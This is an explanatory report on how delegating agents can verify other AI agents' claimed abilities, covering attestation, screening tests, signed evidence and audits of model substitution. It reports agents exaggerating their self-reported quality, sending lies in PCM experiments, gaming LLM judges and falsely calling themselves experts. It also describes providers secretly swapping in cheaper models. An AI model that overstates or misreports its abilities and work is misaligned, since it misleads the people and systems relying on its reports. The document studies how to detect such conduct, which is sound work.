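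GPT-5.5 scored 98 out of 100 for naming the right tools on 310 tasks that needed them, such as fetching live data. On 398 tasks that a model could do unaided, such as translating or summarising a text, it recognised that it needed no tool 68 per cent of the time, but worked without one only 33 per cent of the time. The corresponding figures were 94 and 59 per cent for the older GPT-5, and 13 and 19 per cent for Qwen3-max.

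These models called tools they didn't need, while the models in the coding experiments were overconfident. Both findings can be true if a missing resource, such as live weather data, is easier to recognise than a missing skill. Some of the extra tool calls may have been sensible precautions, so the low scores don't necessarily indicate poor judgement.

### Adding a track record

Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, try to make self-assessment more useful by combining it with past results. Their system has three agents, all GPT-4 with different instructions, which specialise in reasoning, retrieving facts and writing code. It handles a task like this:

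1. The agent that receives the task states its confidence, from 0 to 1.
2. The system looks up how often that agent has succeeded at this kind of task, and combines the two numbers.
3. If the result is at least 0.5, the agent does the task itself.
4. Otherwise the other agents assess themselves in the same way, and the one with the highest score takes over. If nobody reaches 0.5, all three attempt the task and vote.
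5. The system scores the answer and updates the record of the agent that gave it.

The formula for combining the numbers is:

**confidence = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate**

In one example, the coding agent had to write a function that required some probability theory. Its stated confidence of 0.45 and its record of 0.27 in mathematics gave it a combined score of 0.38. The system passed the task to the reasoning agent, which scored 0.72 and solved it.

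On 700 test tasks, the system got 82.4 per cent right. A single GPT-4 agent got 65.3 per cent, and a majority vote among the three agents got 77.1 per cent with about 50 per cent more calls to the model. The agents responded to difficulty, delegating 10.5 per cent of the easy tasks and 41.5 per cent of the hard ones. Accuracy fell to 78.1 per cent without stated confidence and to 79.2 per cent without updates to the record, which suggests that both contributed.

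The formula still gives a lot of weight to an agent's stated confidence, even when the agent is overconfident. When stated confidence and the record differ by more than 0.3, the system raises the 0.5 threshold by a fifth of the difference. Suppose an agent, like Gemini 3 Pro in the programming experiment, stated a confidence of 0.99 but had a success rate of 0.22. Its combined score would be 0.68 and the threshold would rise only to 0.65, so the agent would keep a task it usually fails. Giving the record more weight would fix this case, but it reduced overall accuracy in Wang and Shu's tests.

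Wang and Shu built the benchmark themselves and ran each test once, and their agents were three versions of one model. The record is also only as reliable as the scoring. Their system compared answers with known solutions or asked GPT-4 to judge them. A planning agent that can't assess a legal opinion can't keep a record of how well lawyers perform, and asking an outside firm for its own record would produce another self-report.

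### What agent cards and tool descriptions leave out

The legal agent's firm gets paid when the planning agent picks its agent, so the firm has a reason to make the agent look good. The agent card gives the firm plenty of freedom to do so. Mittal finds just as much freedom in MCP tool descriptions and in function calling, the format in which developers describe software functions that a model may use.

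From any of these descriptions, a caller can learn what to send and what form the answer will take. None has a standard place for:

- how often the answer is correct;
- which inputs make it less reliable, such as very long contracts;
- what evidence supports the claim;
- when someone should check the claim again.

A reliable agent and a careless one can publish identical descriptions of their abilities. Adding a field for accuracy wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because a firm can type "91 per cent accurate" as easily as "German contract review".

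### Why free claims carry no information

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how a market for used cars can fail when only the sellers know which cars are bad. Buyers won't pay the full price of a good car for one that may be bad, so owners of good cars keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Mittal applies this analysis to agents.

Suppose good legal agents handle 92 per cent of contracts correctly, bad ones handle 55 per cent correctly, and half of all agents are good. Suppose also that a buyer pays $1 per review for each percentage point of reliability it expects. It would pay $92 for an agent it knew to be good and $55 for one it knew to be bad. If it can't tell them apart, it pays for the average:

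**0.5 × $92 + 0.5 × $55 = $73.50**

Mittal defines the *overclaim gain*, g, as what a bad agent would gain by passing for a good one. In this example g is $92 − $55, or $37.

Mittal proves by contradiction that if claims cost nothing to make, no claim can separate good agents from bad. Suppose agents advertising "expert in German law" earned $92 and agents advertising "general contract review" earned $55. Any agent making the more modest claim could switch at no cost and earn $37 more. All of them would switch, buyers would learn nothing from the word "expert", and the price would return to $73.50. The same argument applies to any wording, including precise statistics.

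This also removes firms' financial incentive to offer good agents. A firm earns $73.50 per review whether its agent is good or bad, so if a good agent costs $10 more per review to run, the firm is $10 worse off for using it. A firm that could earn $80 elsewhere with its good agent would leave the market. Once only bad agents remain, buyers will pay no more than $55.

Real markets may not get this bad. Some firms are honest even when it costs them money, and a buyer that can recognise bad work won't rehire the agent that did it.

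### When a costly test separates good agents from bad

A test can help if bad agents find it more expensive to pass. Let c_H be the cost of passing for a good agent, and let c be the additional cost for a bad one. In an appendix, Mittal proves that a stable outcome in which buyers can tell the two apart exists exactly when:

**c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H**

The requirement c_H ≤ g makes the test worth taking for a good agent. The requirement c > g − c_H means that c_H + c > g, so a bad agent would spend more on passing than it could gain.

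The main text of the paper gives a simpler condition, c > g. That is the special case in which good agents pass for free. When passing costs them something, the simple condition can fail in either direction. With g at $37:

| Cost to a good agent (c_H) | Extra cost to a bad agent (c) | Is c > g? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | Yes | Only good agents take the test |
| $10 | $30 | No | Only good agents take the test, because a bad one would spend $40 to gain $37 |
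| $40 | $50 | Yes | Nobody takes the test, because even a good agent would spend $40 to gain $37 |

Part of the discrepancy comes from notation. The main text describes c as the total cost of keeping up a false claim, not just the additional cost. On that reading, c > g is the correct condition for bad agents to stay away. But it omits the requirement that good agents find the test worthwhile, and a very expensive certification scheme could attract no applicants.

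A longer test can raise these costs much more for a bad agent than for a good one. Suppose an agent pays $5 for each sitting, may try again with new questions as often as it likes, and needs a pass for each review it sells. If the test has one question, a good agent spends $5.43 on average before it passes and a bad one spends $9.09. Both will pay that to gain $37, so the test doesn't separate them. If the test has ten questions and the agent must answer all of them correctly, a good agent needs 2.3 sittings on average and spends about $12, while a bad agent needs 395 and spends almost $2,000.

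Reputation can add to the cost of a false claim. Mittal estimates the future income that an exposed firm loses as roughly:

**δ ÷ (1 − δ) × p × g**

Here p is the chance that buyers catch the firm in a given period, and δ is the value the firm puts on a dollar next period compared with a dollar now. If δ is 0.9, the expected loss is 9 × p × g, which exceeds the gain whenever p is more than one in nine. For legal opinions p could easily be lower, because buyers may discover a mistake only if the contract ends up in court. The expected loss is even smaller if the firm can discard a bad name and register a new agent.

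Mittal's simulation of delegation chains started from a simulated market, in which firms repeatedly chose whether to pay for a good agent and what to advertise. Half had good agents at the start. When claims were free, almost all stopped paying for good agents within a few rounds, and the reliability that buyers got fell to 55 per cent. With a test that cost bad agents 1.5 times what they could gain by overclaiming, 58 per cent of firms had good agents, and buyers got close to 92 per cent reliability because they could see which agents to hire. The results match the algebra but rest on the same assumed figures as the chain simulation.

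Mittal's proofs assume that every firm knows whether its own agent is good, but the experiments on self-assessment suggest that a firm relying on its agent's confidence may sincerely believe a bad agent is good. The test fee wouldn't deter such a firm from entering its agent. The agent would fail and the firm would lose the fee, but buyers would still learn that the agent is bad, so a test is useful against honest mistakes too.

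### Choosing the agent with the highest claim

Mittal's buyers ignore free claims and pay for average quality. A buyer that believes the claims can do worse than one that chooses at random. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) demonstrates this with ten simulated delegates whose true quality ranges from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven report their quality to within 0.02. The other three exaggerate by 0.35 to 0.45, so their claims are the highest.

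Prakash compared three ways of assigning 100 tasks, and then tried the same comparison on ten reasoning tasks with real Claude models:

| How the router chose a delegate | Simulated quality (0 to 1) | Claude models (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 9.30 |
| By the highest self-reported score | 0.55 | 8.90 |
| By the highest "attested" score | 0.95 | 9.30 |

When the router relied on self-reports, it sent every simulated task to an agent that exaggerated its ability. Choosing the agent with the highest claim is worse than choosing at random whenever that agent is below average, as it was in this pool.

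In other pools, self-reports are often unreliable. Prakash varied the share of exaggerators, the size of their exaggerations and the number of delegates across 36 combinations. Choosing by self-report did worse than choosing at random in 10 of them, mainly where at least 30 per cent of the delegates exaggerated by a medium or large amount. Where few delegates exaggerated, or they exaggerated only modestly, self-reports could still beat random choice. A delegator in an honest market would therefore lose something by ignoring agent cards altogether, but it can't tell from the cards whether the market is honest.

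The 0.95 is better understood as a ceiling on what perfect attestation could achieve in this pool than as evidence that attestation works. In the "attested" condition, the router received each delegate's true quality directly from the simulation. The simulation did not include an attester who tested delegates and could make mistakes or take bribes.

The test with real models provides even weaker evidence. The delegates were Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and a copy of Haiku that Prakash had restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted copy claimed the highest quality, so the router sent it every task when it relied on claims. Attested routing always chose Sonnet, which also scored the answers, but the results only equalled those of random choice. The test used ten easy tasks, too few to conclude much from a difference of 0.4 points, and gave no sign that attestation improved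 the results.

### The reviewer without the policies

Prakash programmed the router to treat whatever it read as true. Ma and colleagues let language models make the choice in another of EAIR's simulated office workflows, and the models also often chose badly.

In this workflow, a company is considering a software contract worth $180,000 a year and wants an answer within 12 hours. A procurement agent can send the contract to a legal, a commercial or a generalist reviewer. Each reviewer bids for the job by reporting its ability, confidence and expected speed. The contract contains a serious defect that a reviewer can confirm only by checking the company's policies, which only the legal reviewer can open. The procurement agent picks one reviewer and summarises its report for an approval officer.

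In 149 of 240 runs, or 62.1 per cent, the procurement agent passed over the legal reviewer. The rate varied widely between the ten models:

| Model | Runs that bypassed the legal reviewer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 79.2% |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% |
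| Qwen 3.5 397B | 87.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 91.7% |

Each model had only 24 runs, so the order of adjacent models in the table means little, but the gap between the top and bottom models is too large to be chance. The same model played every role in a run, so the table reflects both how each model bids and how it chooses between bids.

Workflows that bypassed the legal reviewer were also less likely to find the defect. Of the changes that Ma and colleagues tried, removing the time pressure did most to improve both the choice of reviewer and the detection of the defect, which suggests that promises of a quick turnaround had influenced the choice. The approval officer was badly placed to notice the problem, since the reviewer's identity reached the approval stage in only nine runs. Even so, the full series of failures, from the wrong reviewer through to approval, occurred in only six runs,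 because a routing mistake doesn't always get past the later steps.

Ma and colleagues suggest a control at the approval step, where the officer should see substantive evidence from the review before signing. After they repaired the workflow, the routing failure did not recur in 20 new runs, and in all 20 the defective contract was escalated instead of signed. They also describe a risk they did not test. If generalist agents see confident bids winning, they may start to call themselves experts in later rounds without getting better at the work.

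All three reviewers in a run used the same model, so the losing bidder's decisive advantage was its access to the policies, which is a matter of authority rather than ability. This mistake is easy to prevent, because the procurement agent could have checked the company's access records to see which agents can open the policies, instead of asking the bidders. No such record exists for knowledge of German law, so someone has to test the agent for it.

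## How can an agent's ability be tested before it gets the task?

The planning agent needs better evidence of the legal agent's ability than the legal agent's own card. It could look for existing evidence, such as a test result or a record of past work. It could also send the legal agent a few screening challenges, which are test tasks with known answers, before giving it the real contract.

### Four kinds of evidence

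Prakash proposes that every quality score carry a label showing where it came from. From weakest to strongest, the labels are:

| Label | Who produced the score | Example for the legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-claimed | The agent or its firm | The card lists "German contract review" |
| Runtime-observed | The software that routes tasks, from recent calls | The agent did well on 40 earlier reviews |
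| Issuer-attested | A third party the delegator trusts | A legal institute tested the agent and signed the result |
| Externally benchmarked | A benchmarking service with a standard set of tasks | The agent has a score on a contract-law benchmark |

A router can then ignore self-claims or give them less weight. In Prakash's example, a self-claimed reasoning score of 0.95 counts for less than a benchmarked score of 0.85.

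This order is a reasonable default because the higher-ranked scores are mostly harder for the agent's firm to influence. But an independent score can still be irrelevant or out of date. The earlier AgentBench credential, with its sub-score for web shopping, ranks near the top. A record of 40 German contract reviews that a lawyer later checked ranks lower, but would be much better evidence for this job. Prakash wants routers to consider relevance and age too, but gives no formula for weighing them against the label.

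Observed performance can be weak evidence of an agent's ability. For example, a record of legal opinions that nobody checked shows little more than that the agent answered.

Anyone can repeat a public benchmark, but a model may have seen the questions in training. An attester can guard against this by keeping its questions private, though outsiders then can't repeat the test.

### What an attestation needs to contain

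Mittal gives an example of a useful description. An agent summarises indemnification clauses with a reliability of about 0.91, measured on a named benchmark of a stated size and date. Its accuracy falls on inputs longer than about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. The result applies to version 3.2 and is valid for 30 days. An attestation for the legal agent might look like this:

| Field | Example |
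|---|---|
| Task type | Finding invalid liability clauses in supplier contracts under German law |
| Success rate | 91% |
| Sample size | 100 contracts |
| Conditions | German text, up to 8,000 tokens, access to a statute database, high reasoning effort, one attempt |
| Software version | Agent 3.2 and the exact model it runs on |
| Date and expiry | Tested on 1 December 2026, valid for 30 days |
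| Evidence | The attester's signature and a link to the test transcripts |

A larger sample measures an agent's success rate more precisely. If an agent gets 91 of 100 contracts right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 84 to 95 per cent. If it gets 910 of 1,000 right, the interval narrows to between 89 and 93 per cent.

The conditions of a test can affect an agent's score as much as the choice of model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests models on questions that are easy for people. Reducing reasoning effort from the highest setting to low cut GPT-6.2 Astra's score for consistently correct answers from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 67.6 to 35.3 per cent, but hardly changed Gemini 4 Neon's. If a firm runs its agent on a cheaper setting than the one tested, a delegator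 therefore can't estimate the agent's ability by subtracting a standard amount from its test score.

An attestation should report refusals separately from wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues counted both as failures, and refusals lowered Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 67.4 to 63.0 per cent. A refusal harms a delegator much less than a wrong answer does, because the delegator can ask another agent.

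The version and expiry date matter because a firm can replace the model behind an agent while the card stays the same.

### How many challenges are enough?

If an agent succeeds at a share p of tasks, and its successes are independent, then:

**chance of passing n challenges in a row = pⁿ**

Take Mittal's two assumed agents, a good one that succeeds at 92 per cent of tasks and a bad one that succeeds at 55 per cent. The bad agent passes five challenges in a row only 5 per cent of the time, but the good agent does so only 66 per cent of the time. Demanding a perfect score therefore keeps out most bad agents but also turns away a third of the good ones. A longer test that tolerates some mistakes does better on both counts:

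| Test | Good agent passes | Bad agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 right out of 5 | 66% | 5% |
| At least 9 right out of 10 | 81% | 2% |
| At least 16 right out of 20 | 98% | 2% |

The meaning of a pass also depends on how common good agents are. If half of all agents are good, an agent that passes all five challenges has a 93 per cent chance of being good. If only one in ten is good, that chance falls to 59 per cent. A delegator that keeps trying candidates until one passes should be especially careful, because among 20 bad agents there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes all five.

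It takes many more challenges to show that an agent is highly reliable. Suppose the company wants 95 per cent confidence that the legal agent succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. It needs a run of successes so long that an agent below that standard would manage it less than 5 per cent of the time:

**0.95ⁿ < 0.05**

The smallest n that works is 59, or 299 for 99 per cent reliability. Dividing 3 by the failure rate the delegator will accept gives about the same numbers, 60 and 300.

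Even an excellent agent can fail such a test. One that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 challenges without a mistake. If the company allows one mistake, it needs 93 challenges for the same confidence, and this agent's chance of passing rises to 76 per cent.

These calculations assume that the challenges resemble the real work and that the agent treats both the same way. Fifty-nine correct answers about short standard contracts would be weak evidence that the agent can handle a long negotiated one.

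### Who writes the test, and who pays for it?

The planning agent needs the right answer to grade a challenge, and it doesn't know German law. It could use clauses that German courts have already ruled on, but the legal agent's model may have been trained on those rulings. A German lawyer would have to write new clauses and work out the answers.

Suppose each new challenge costs $50, each wrong opinion costs the company $1,000, and half of the available agents are good. An agent chosen at random gives a wrong opinion 26.5 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of $265 per review. The expected loss falls to $106 for an agent that has passed five challenges in a row. If the company drops each candidate at its first mistake, it needs about nine challenges on average to find an agent that passes. That costs about $450 and saves $159 per review, so the screening pays for itself by the third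 review but isn't worth the money for a single contract.

Fifty-nine challenges would cost one company $2,950, but if 200 companies shared the result, each would pay only $14.75. Mittal's main argument for attestation is that sharing avoids waste, since good challenges are expensive to design and every caller would otherwise have to repeat them. Mittal estimates that screening adds at most one call for each new pairing of an agent and a task. That seems far too low, because a bad agent would pass a single challenge 55 per cent of the time.

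If delegators have to pay for the shared test, each has a reason to wait for another to pay. Having the agent's firm pay is simpler, because the firm can show the same attestation to every customer. The fee also discourages firms that expect their agents to fail. But the attester then earns its money from the firms it judges, so a delegator with a lot at stake could add a few fresh challenges of its own.

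Mittal regards attestation as an optional way to save money, because a caller that trusts no attester can screen agents itself. That works if the caller can grade the answers. The planning agent can't, so it would have to buy graded challenges and trust their supplier instead.

### Testing whether an agent keeps to its card

Red Hat released AgentTrust, an open-source testing tool, in August 2026. It checks whether an agent stays within the skills on its card. Red Hat's example is a weather agent that claims to look up current conditions. AgentTrust tests it as follows:

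1. It reads the card and generates three kinds of request. An in-scope request asks for the weather in Paris. An out-of-scope request asks the agent to schedule a meeting. A near-miss request asks how much snow Boston got last winter, which sounds like a weather lookup but needs historical data.
2. It sends each request to the agent, and a language model rates the reply from 0 to 1 for how well it respects the agent's stated scope.
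3. If it has access to the agent's logs, it looks up which tools the agent called. The tools that the agent uses for in-scope requests become the baseline for normal behaviour.
4. A language model checks whether each tool in the baseline fits a skill on the card. Otherwise an agent that always used an undeclared tool would look normal.
5. It adjusts the ratings according to the logs.

The adjustments are:

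| What the logs show | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No violation | The rating stands |
| The agent used a declared tool for an out-of-scope request | The rating falls by half |
| The agent answered from memory when it should have used a tool | The rating falls to zero |
| The agent used an undeclared tool | The agent's entire trust score falls to zero |
| A tool returned an error | The request does not count |

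Some failures appear in the logs but not in the reply. An agent might politely decline a request after calling a tool that isn't listed on its card. Its reply would get a high rating, but the tool call would reduce its trust score to zero. In the opposite case, the weather agent describes Tokyo's general climate without looking up today's weather. The reply may sound fine, but the agent hasn't provided the service described on its card.

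Red Hat found that violations cluster around near-miss requests, though it gives no figures. For the legal agent, a near miss might be a request about a liability clause under Austrian law. The vocabulary is almost the same as in requests the agent should accept, so it might answer when it should decline.

The planning agent couldn't run the full test because it can't see the legal firm's logs and would have to rely on the replies alone. An attester could do better if the firm agreed to share its logs. Red Hat also acknowledges that a language model used as judge may share the agent's blind spots, and that an agent could learn to write replies that appeal to the judge's biases. The baseline is also unreliable for agents with dozens of tools, since the test requests may never trigger some of the legitimate tools.

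A high score would not show that the legal agent is good at law, because it could decline every question about tax or Austria and still apply the wrong section of the German Civil Code. The test also favours vague cards, because an agent that advertises "legal help" has fewer requests to refuse.

### A test for being an agent at all

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that admits people to a website and keeps programs out. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a reversed version that admits AI agents and keeps out people and simple scripts.

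The test has three rounds. In each, the agent receives a technical passage averaging about 500 words and has 15 seconds to answer a question about it. Later passages refer to earlier ones. To pass, the agent has to understand the text, remember it and send its answers over the web, all of which people can do, but not in 15 seconds.

The researchers ran 20 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that used the model Claude Opus 4.6. Its median time per round was 7.1 seconds. They didn't test any people, but calculated from typical reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds for a round of average length. The gap is wide enough that testing people would probably not change the conclusion about speed.

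The evidence that agents pass is weaker. Xu and colleagues report that 18 of the 20 sessions (90 per cent) stayed within the time limit, but this figure doesn't measure whether the answers were right. Twenty full sessions would have had 60 rounds, and the researchers recorded only 47. The server ends a session after a wrong or late answer, which cuts at most two rounds, so at least seven sessions must have ended early. At most 13 of the 20 (65 per cent) can therefore have passed. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote the passages it was tested on, so other models might do worse.

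A pass would show the planning agent only that the legal agent can read quickly and follow instructions, which an agent that knows no German law could also do. The time limit could also exclude a skilled agent that reasons slowly. Xu and colleagues suggest that two agents could write passages to test each other when they first meet. This works for reading comprehension because whoever writes a passage knows the answers. The planning agent couldn't write a test of German law in the same way.

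### A registry that tests its members

*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a registry that tests agents before listing them. The creator submits the agent's code, settings and description, and the registry then deploys the agent and verifies its claimed abilities. Detailed records stay on ordinary servers, while a digital fingerprint of the verification result goes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter.

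Because the registry deploys the agent itself, it should be able to test the same code that customers will use. The fingerprint lets anyone check that nobody has changed the result since the test, but it doesn't show that the test was demanding. Goenka and colleagues present a design but no experiment, so it is still unknown how well the registry's verdicts predict an agent's performance.

Delegators would also have to read the records carefully. One sample record has a "success_rate" of 0.995, but this is an operating statistic for one of the agent's web addresses, listed next to its response time. An agent that quickly returned bad legal opinions could presumably score just as well. TessIndex does help when another registry scores the same agent differently, because it keeps both scores and their sources instead of merging them.

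Creators pay for all this through a subscription, plus a fee if they launch a tradable token linked to their agent. These payments fund the tests, but they also give the registry a financial interest in listing more agents.

### Could ability have a unit?

Attestations would be easier to compare if ability were measured in a common unit. A company could then require "level 4" for contracts and accept "level 2" for internal memos. The best-known candidate is the *50 per cent time horizon* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time that people typically need for tasks the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

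In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones.

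A delegator usually wants much better odds than 50 per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour's worth of work. A 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would then shrink as follows:

| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 95% | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |

The horizon also depends on which tasks the testers choose. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time for horizons since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. The uncertainty for any one model can also be large. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that the interval was so wide partly because the test had few very long tasks.

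Equal steps on the scale don't represent equal gains either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI ability has this problem. A higher score usually means a better model, but the size of the gap between two scores has no fixed meaning.

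It is also unclear how well a horizon carries over to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. This suggests that a horizon from one kind of work can be very misleading about another. It doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks badly, because the internal work was messier than those tasks.

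Legal judgement may be further still from the tasks on which models do best. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A delegator can use an agent's success rate on a named type of task to calculate what the agent is worth, though such a rate is less elegant than a universal level. If an agent's success rate at reviewing the company's kind of contract rises from 92 to 96 per cent, the agent makes half as many mistakes. If each mistake costs $1,000, the better agent is worth $40 more per review.

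### Why average scores mislead delegators

Even a success rate for the right type of task can be misleading, because performance can vary widely within that type. Suppose the legal agent gets right 98 per cent of short contracts and 70 per cent of long ones, and three-quarters of the test contracts are short. Its average success rate is 91 per cent, but a company with a long contract should expect only a 70 per cent chance of a correct result.

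An average also doesn't show whether an agent would get the same task right every time. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of a question and three close variants that change details such as names or layout. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models. From the results they calculated how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row:

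| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Small differences between models on a single try became large ones on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on all 16. The all-16 score matters more to a company that sends an agent a steady stream of similar work and can't check each result.

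If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread evenly at random, it would have got all 16 right only 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions it almost always got wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Asking an agent the same question twice can expose mistakes on questions it sometimes gets right, but not on those it always gets wrong.

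Models that passed one version of a question could also fail another. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had failures on only one version. The legal agent might therefore pass a challenge about one liability clause and fail on a near copy. Switching agents may not help, since different models often failed on the same version, as 15 of the 18 models did in one family.

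People may also be bad at guessing which questions will expose an agent's weaknesses. Human testers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects in pictures, which the models often got wrong. A lawyer who tests an AI agent only with questions that other lawyers would find hard might miss the mistakes the agent is most likely to make.

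The percentages don't carry over to legal work. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the models worked without tools. But the method would suit an attester of legal agents. A lawyer could work out the answers for 25 contracts and prepare three variants of each, with different names and clause orders. Running each original and variant four times would give 400 results for little more than the cost of writing the contracts. The attester could then publish the average score and the share of contracts that the agent got right every time.

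## How can an attestation be faked, and what exposes the fake?

Suppose an attester runs such a test on the legal agent and signs a statement that it got 91 per cent of the contracts right. The planning agent can check the signature in about a millisecond. But the legal firm may have changed the model since the test, the agent may have forwarded the questions to a better one, or the attester may have made up the score. The signature would be valid in all three cases, so exposing a fake requires other evidence.

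### Signed lies

Signing an agent card doesn't make its claims true, and Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, measured how little such signatures help a receiving agent. In Ghosh's example, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order, saying that a person called Alice has approved the refund and that the refund software has passed its tests. The receiver can verify who sent the message, but it doesn't know whether to trust that sender.

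PCM, short for Proof-Carrying Messages, makes the sender attach evidence that it could not have written itself:

1. The agent's tool calls go through a signer, a separate service that the agent can't control. The signer records each call in a log that the agent can't edit.
2. For important calls, another service runs the tool and reports the result, so the record doesn't depend on the agent's account.
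3. The agent attaches the relevant records to its message, and the signer signs the whole message.
4. The receiver checks the signatures and records. It accepts a claim as proven only if someone other than the agent recorded the evidence for it. Otherwise it marks the claim as unproven, or as failed if the records contradict it.

Ghosh tried this on 926 messages, 712 of them lies, and compared PCM with models of existing protocols:

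| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted (of 712) | Honest messages accepted (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 | 83 |
| A signed agent card | 712 | 83 |
| A signature on each request, with a check for repeats | 682 | 83 |
| Records in a public log | 550 | 83 |
| Signed payment mandates | 504 | 67 |
| Request signatures, log and mandates together | 365 | 67 |
| PCM | 10 | 69 |

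PCM marked 12 of the other honest messages as unproven and rejected two. The ten lies it accepted all cited real events whose results no longer held. In five of them, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the suite had then failed.

Ghosh designed both PCM and the lies. Ghosh also built the rival protocols from their specifications instead of running their software, so their figures are rough.

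PCM covers four kinds of claim: that a test suite passed, that an agent reached a website, that it wrote a file, and that a named person approved something. It could prove that a German lawyer approved the legal agent's opinion, but not that the opinion is right. PCM also assumes an honest signer. It is a good defence against an agent that an attacker has taken over, but a dishonest legal firm that ran its own signer could record whatever it liked. The planning agent should therefore accept records only from a signer that the legal firm doesn't control.

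### When a cheaper model does the work

The legal firm could pass the attester's test with a strong model and use a cheaper one for its customers. It doesn't have to switch completely. Suppose the strong model gets 92 per cent of contracts right, the cheap one gets 55 per cent right, and the firm sends one contract in ten to the cheap one. Its success rate becomes:

**0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 55% = 88.3%**

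A customer would have to grade about 375 reviews to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing this drop, even if it accepted a 5 per cent risk of accusing an honest firm.

Some sellers do seem to substitute one model for another, at least at the disreputable end of the market. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They identified 17 of these services, whose addresses appeared in 187 research papers, and audited 24 endpoints at three popular ones. Eleven endpoints failed a check that tries to identify a model from its answers, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On the medical benchmark MedQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the shadow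 services.

These resellers break the model makers' rules, so their failure rate can't be used to estimate how often an established law firm would cheat. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as support for the suspicion that the model was swapped, not as proof, and warn that passing the check once doesn't establish which model will answer later requests. The law firm could also be deceived itself. If it buys access to its model from a dishonest reseller, it may sincerely advertise a model that its customers never get.

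Simple audits are easy to defeat. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify themselves, but a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama made the answers much less reliable. They also trained software to tell models apart by their writing, a method that had distinguished different models with about 98 per cent accuracy in earlier research. When the software had to tell models from compressed versions of themselves, which store the same numbers less precisely, its accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This may matter little to a delegator, since a compressed model keeps much of its ability. More seriously, a provider can recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

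*API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, is a more sensitive audit that needs only ordinary answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes the method as follows:

1. The auditor sends 200 requests to the provider.
2. Using its own copy of the advertised model, it calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it.
3. It adjusts for differences in settings, such as how much randomness the provider allows. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute produces individual answers that stand out.
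4. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flags the provider if there are more than honest settings would explain.

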